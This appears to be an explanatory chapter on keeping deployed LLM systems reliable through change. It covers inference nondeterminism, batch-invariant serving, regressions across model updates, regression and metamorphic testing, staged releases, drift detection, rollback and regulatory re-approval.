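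A programmer who edits one routine in ordinary software can often show that the rest still works as before. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so any answer may change, and a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. Rewriting a prompt can also affect every reply. A new tool lets the agent take actions that the rules don't mention, so a rule about refunds won't stop it from giving away store credit. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask about things that the 500 requests never covered, even though the software is the same. If the shop rents its model, the provider can replace it without telling anyone.

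### Why one prompt gets several answers

A language model's replies can vary even when nobody has changed anything, usually because the program samples each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An operator can make this sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator. The operator can also avoid random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token.

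Replies still vary at temperature zero, as Ouyang and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and for each request it adds up long lists of numbers. Each processor core can do a whole sum alone when the batch is large, but when it is small, splitting each sum between several cores and combining their subtotals is faster. Because computers round, the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped, just as Szász and colleagues' backdoors depended on the order of additions.

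The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. The server would give the same replies if it received exactly the same batches again, but a user can't control who else is using it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

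Other variations affect whether the answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text of 790 replies and the final answer to 33 problems, while overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. For Llama-3.1-70B, 16 answers changed. The effect can be larger for models that reason at length. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites earlier tests in which accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

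### The price of identical replies

Batch-invariant software adds the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab used it to get 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman prompt. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds with the software and 26 seconds without it.

Developers of the two main open-source programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added similar modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent. SGLang's mode also accepts a seed for each request, so replies are repeatable at temperatures above zero. LMSYS still recommends it mainly for debugging.

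The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, but the server had to run the whole batch through the slower code, and throughput fell by 56 per cent. *LLM-42* proposes a system that generates text at full speed, recomputes it in a fixed order and discards any tokens that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size, because batch-invariant code reduced throughput by up to 74 per cent in its tests.

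Xin and colleagues found that much of this slowdown is avoidable. Many fast routines already give each request the same result in any batch, and results vary because the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, holds constant the few values that determine which routine the server uses. It took 4 to 17 per cent longer per token than the standard settings, whereas the built-in repeatable modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long. The operator has to tune Detent for the expected traffic. In the worst case, settings tuned for one kind of traffic made another kind about four times slower.

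Detent's replies match only within one deployment, so changing the number of processors can change them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes a system meant to give identical results on different types of processor by using only arithmetic operations that every type rounds the same way.

A repeatable system also repeats its mistakes. In Xin and colleagues' tests, SGLang's repeatable mode gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same score of 93.63 per cent at every load, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. Repeatability helps an engineer reproduce a failure and confirm a repair, but it can also hide how close the model came to another answer. A single repeatable run of the Feynman prompt would show only one of the two birthplaces. A tester needs many runs with different seeds to find out how often an agent might pay the wrong supplier.

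### Thirty projects in eight environments

The surrounding software can also change results in systems without a language model. Rahman and colleagues ran 30 open-source Python projects on Travis CI, a service that builds and tests software. The baseline was Ubuntu Linux 16.04 with Python 3.7 and an AMD64 processor, and each of seven other configurations differed from it in one respect. They ran every project 50 times in each configuration. The table shows how many of the 30 projects had a statistically significant and non-negligible difference from their baseline results.

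| Change from the baseline | Model performance | Processing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 7 | 29 | 30 |
| Windows | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Ubuntu 18.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 | 3 | 23 | 23 |
| Python 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python 3.8 | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| ARM64 processor | 6 | 28 | 28 |

Model performance, a score such as a classifier's accuracy, fell by an average of 4.2 per cent on Windows and rose by an average of 1.4 per cent on macOS. The other average changes were between −0.7 and +2 per cent. Most of the significant differences count as "large" on Cliff's delta, but this measure reflects how little two sets of runs overlap, so even a very small difference counts as large if it appears in every run.

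The cost figures mostly reflect Travis CI's prices. Running the projects on macOS cost 1,085 per cent more than on Linux, because the jobs took 2.4 times as long and each minute cost five times as much. The processing time includes starting a virtual machine and installing libraries, so it doesn't show how fast the models themselves ran.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that different library versions explain some of the differences. The study probably understates the problem, because it includes only projects that ran in all eight configurations. Most of the projects they started with failed to build in at least one.

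### New versions that undo correct answers

Replacing the model usually matters more than replacing the operating system. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same prompts to have successive versions of several models grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for the grade directly, and the other had the model score the passage against a list of questions. The table shows how often the grade matched a human assessor's on one of the two test collections.

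| Change of model | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |

The same update could make one prompt work better and the other worse, so a shop can't predict from a model's general reputation how well it will work with the shop's own prompt. Higher average accuracy also hid new errors. With the direct prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but Yu and colleagues report that it got 5.7 per cent of cases wrong that the older version had got right.

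Some of that 5.7 per cent may be run-to-run variation. When Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini Flash tests three times, the averages hardly moved, but individual answers can change while averages stay steady, as they did in Xin and colleagues' tests. Variation of this kind can't explain a 20-point drop like GPT-5 Mini's.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a question that a model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, after each of the five updates studied, the new model failed at least 8 per cent of the problems the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs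 that could be used to send risky requests back to the old model. The new model's own confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities more often helped with code and harder mathematics. No sign worked for every update. The method also requires keeping both models in service and having access to their probabilities, and it was tested only on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

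### Before a new version reaches everyone

Pinning means specifying an exact version of the model, the libraries and the prompt, so that they change only when the operator decides. It doesn't detect changes, and it covers only what the operator controls. A provider may update the software that runs a model without changing the model's weights. That software changes quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that developers merged 1,918 changes into vLLM, one such program, in June 2026 alone. Pinning also delays security fixes, so operators can't pin everything indefinitely.

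When the operator updates the model, regression tests run the old cases on the new version. They catch broken formats well. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which some Claude models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. It also reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but ordinary sampling variation could also explain a single failure.

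The tester should compare the old and new versions case by case, because an update that repairs eight answers and breaks five shows up in the total only as a gain of three. The tester should also run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary without an update. The test will miss any fault that none of the cases triggers. If all 500 refund requests in a test succeed and are a fair sample of real ones, the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That still allows up to about 60 failures in 10,000 requests.

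Metamorphic tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, moving the delivery date and today's date forward by a week shouldn't change a refund decision, and neither should a different customer name. A program can generate thousands of such pairs of inputs without anyone labelling them. But an agent that refuses every refund would pass both tests, because its decision never changes.

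In a staged release, the operator sends a small share of real requests to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This exposes faults that appear only with real customers and limits the number of people affected. Rare faults can get through the early stages. If a fault affects one request in 2,000, a stage of 1,000 requests has a 39 per cent chance of including it, while a stage of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance. A fault may also go unnoticed for weeks if its effects are delayed, as with a wrong refund found only at the end of the month.

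### Detecting a change and going back

Drift detection means checking for changes after release. The operator can compare incoming requests with the ones used in testing, which would reveal the first questions about furniture. The operator can also check for changes in the model by regularly sending it the same prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests to a model) over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities of a single token and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. Of the providers that replied, two said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

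Some providers don't reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes without them by searching for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model alters how often each one appears. Because the method is so sensitive, a harmless difference in rounding may trigger an alarm. A model may also answer the probes as before but handle refunds differently. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends also monitoring the application's own results and a few "canary" cases that detect characteristic behaviour.

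Rollback restores the previous version when something goes wrong. It doesn't detect problems, so it depends on the other methods to detect them in time. It also can't recover money the agent has already paid out or correct false entries in the database, and the restored version will use those entries. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, rollback may be impossible.

### When a change requires new approval

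After a known change, engineers have to decide which evidence to renew. Repeating everything is expensive, so it helps to know what each piece of evidence depends on:

| Change | What usually still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | Written rules that use exact facts | Test results, proofs about the network, thresholds of fallible judges |
| New prompt | Written rules, proofs about the network | Test results |
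| New tool | Rules about the existing tools | Whether the rules cover the new tool, and whether it can alter the data they use |
| New hardware or serving software | Proofs about written code | Rounding margins, the monitor's response time, borderline answers |
| New kinds of request | Written rules that use exact facts | Test cases, input sets for proofs, thresholds of fallible judges |

This procedure misses any change that nobody knows about, so an alarm from drift detection should trigger it too.

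The assurance case should identify the exact system that each test or proof covers, the conditions in which the result applies, and the changes that would invalidate it. It should also show how much each claim relies on the learned component. The argument for the purchasing program's cap still holds when the model is replaced, but a guard's pedestrian detector needs its miss rate measured again after retraining.

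Morgan (2026) proposes keeping the model version, data, settings and rules in one versioned record, so that an organisation can reconstruct the context of any decision. This record would help an engineer see which evidence is out of date, though the proposal is untested. Morgan defines stability as the ability to reproduce this context, so a system could count as stable while its decisions got steadily worse.

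In aviation, the current 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 requires most of the evidence to cover the safety monitor and the recovery function, so replacing the learned controller needn't invalidate that evidence. But if the new controller needs the recovery function ten times as often, about ten times as many recoveries will fail, even though the monitor and the recovery function haven't changed.

The European Union's AI Act addresses re-approval more directly. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and included in the first assessment. Morgan lists technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and monitoring after release among the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk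 duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.
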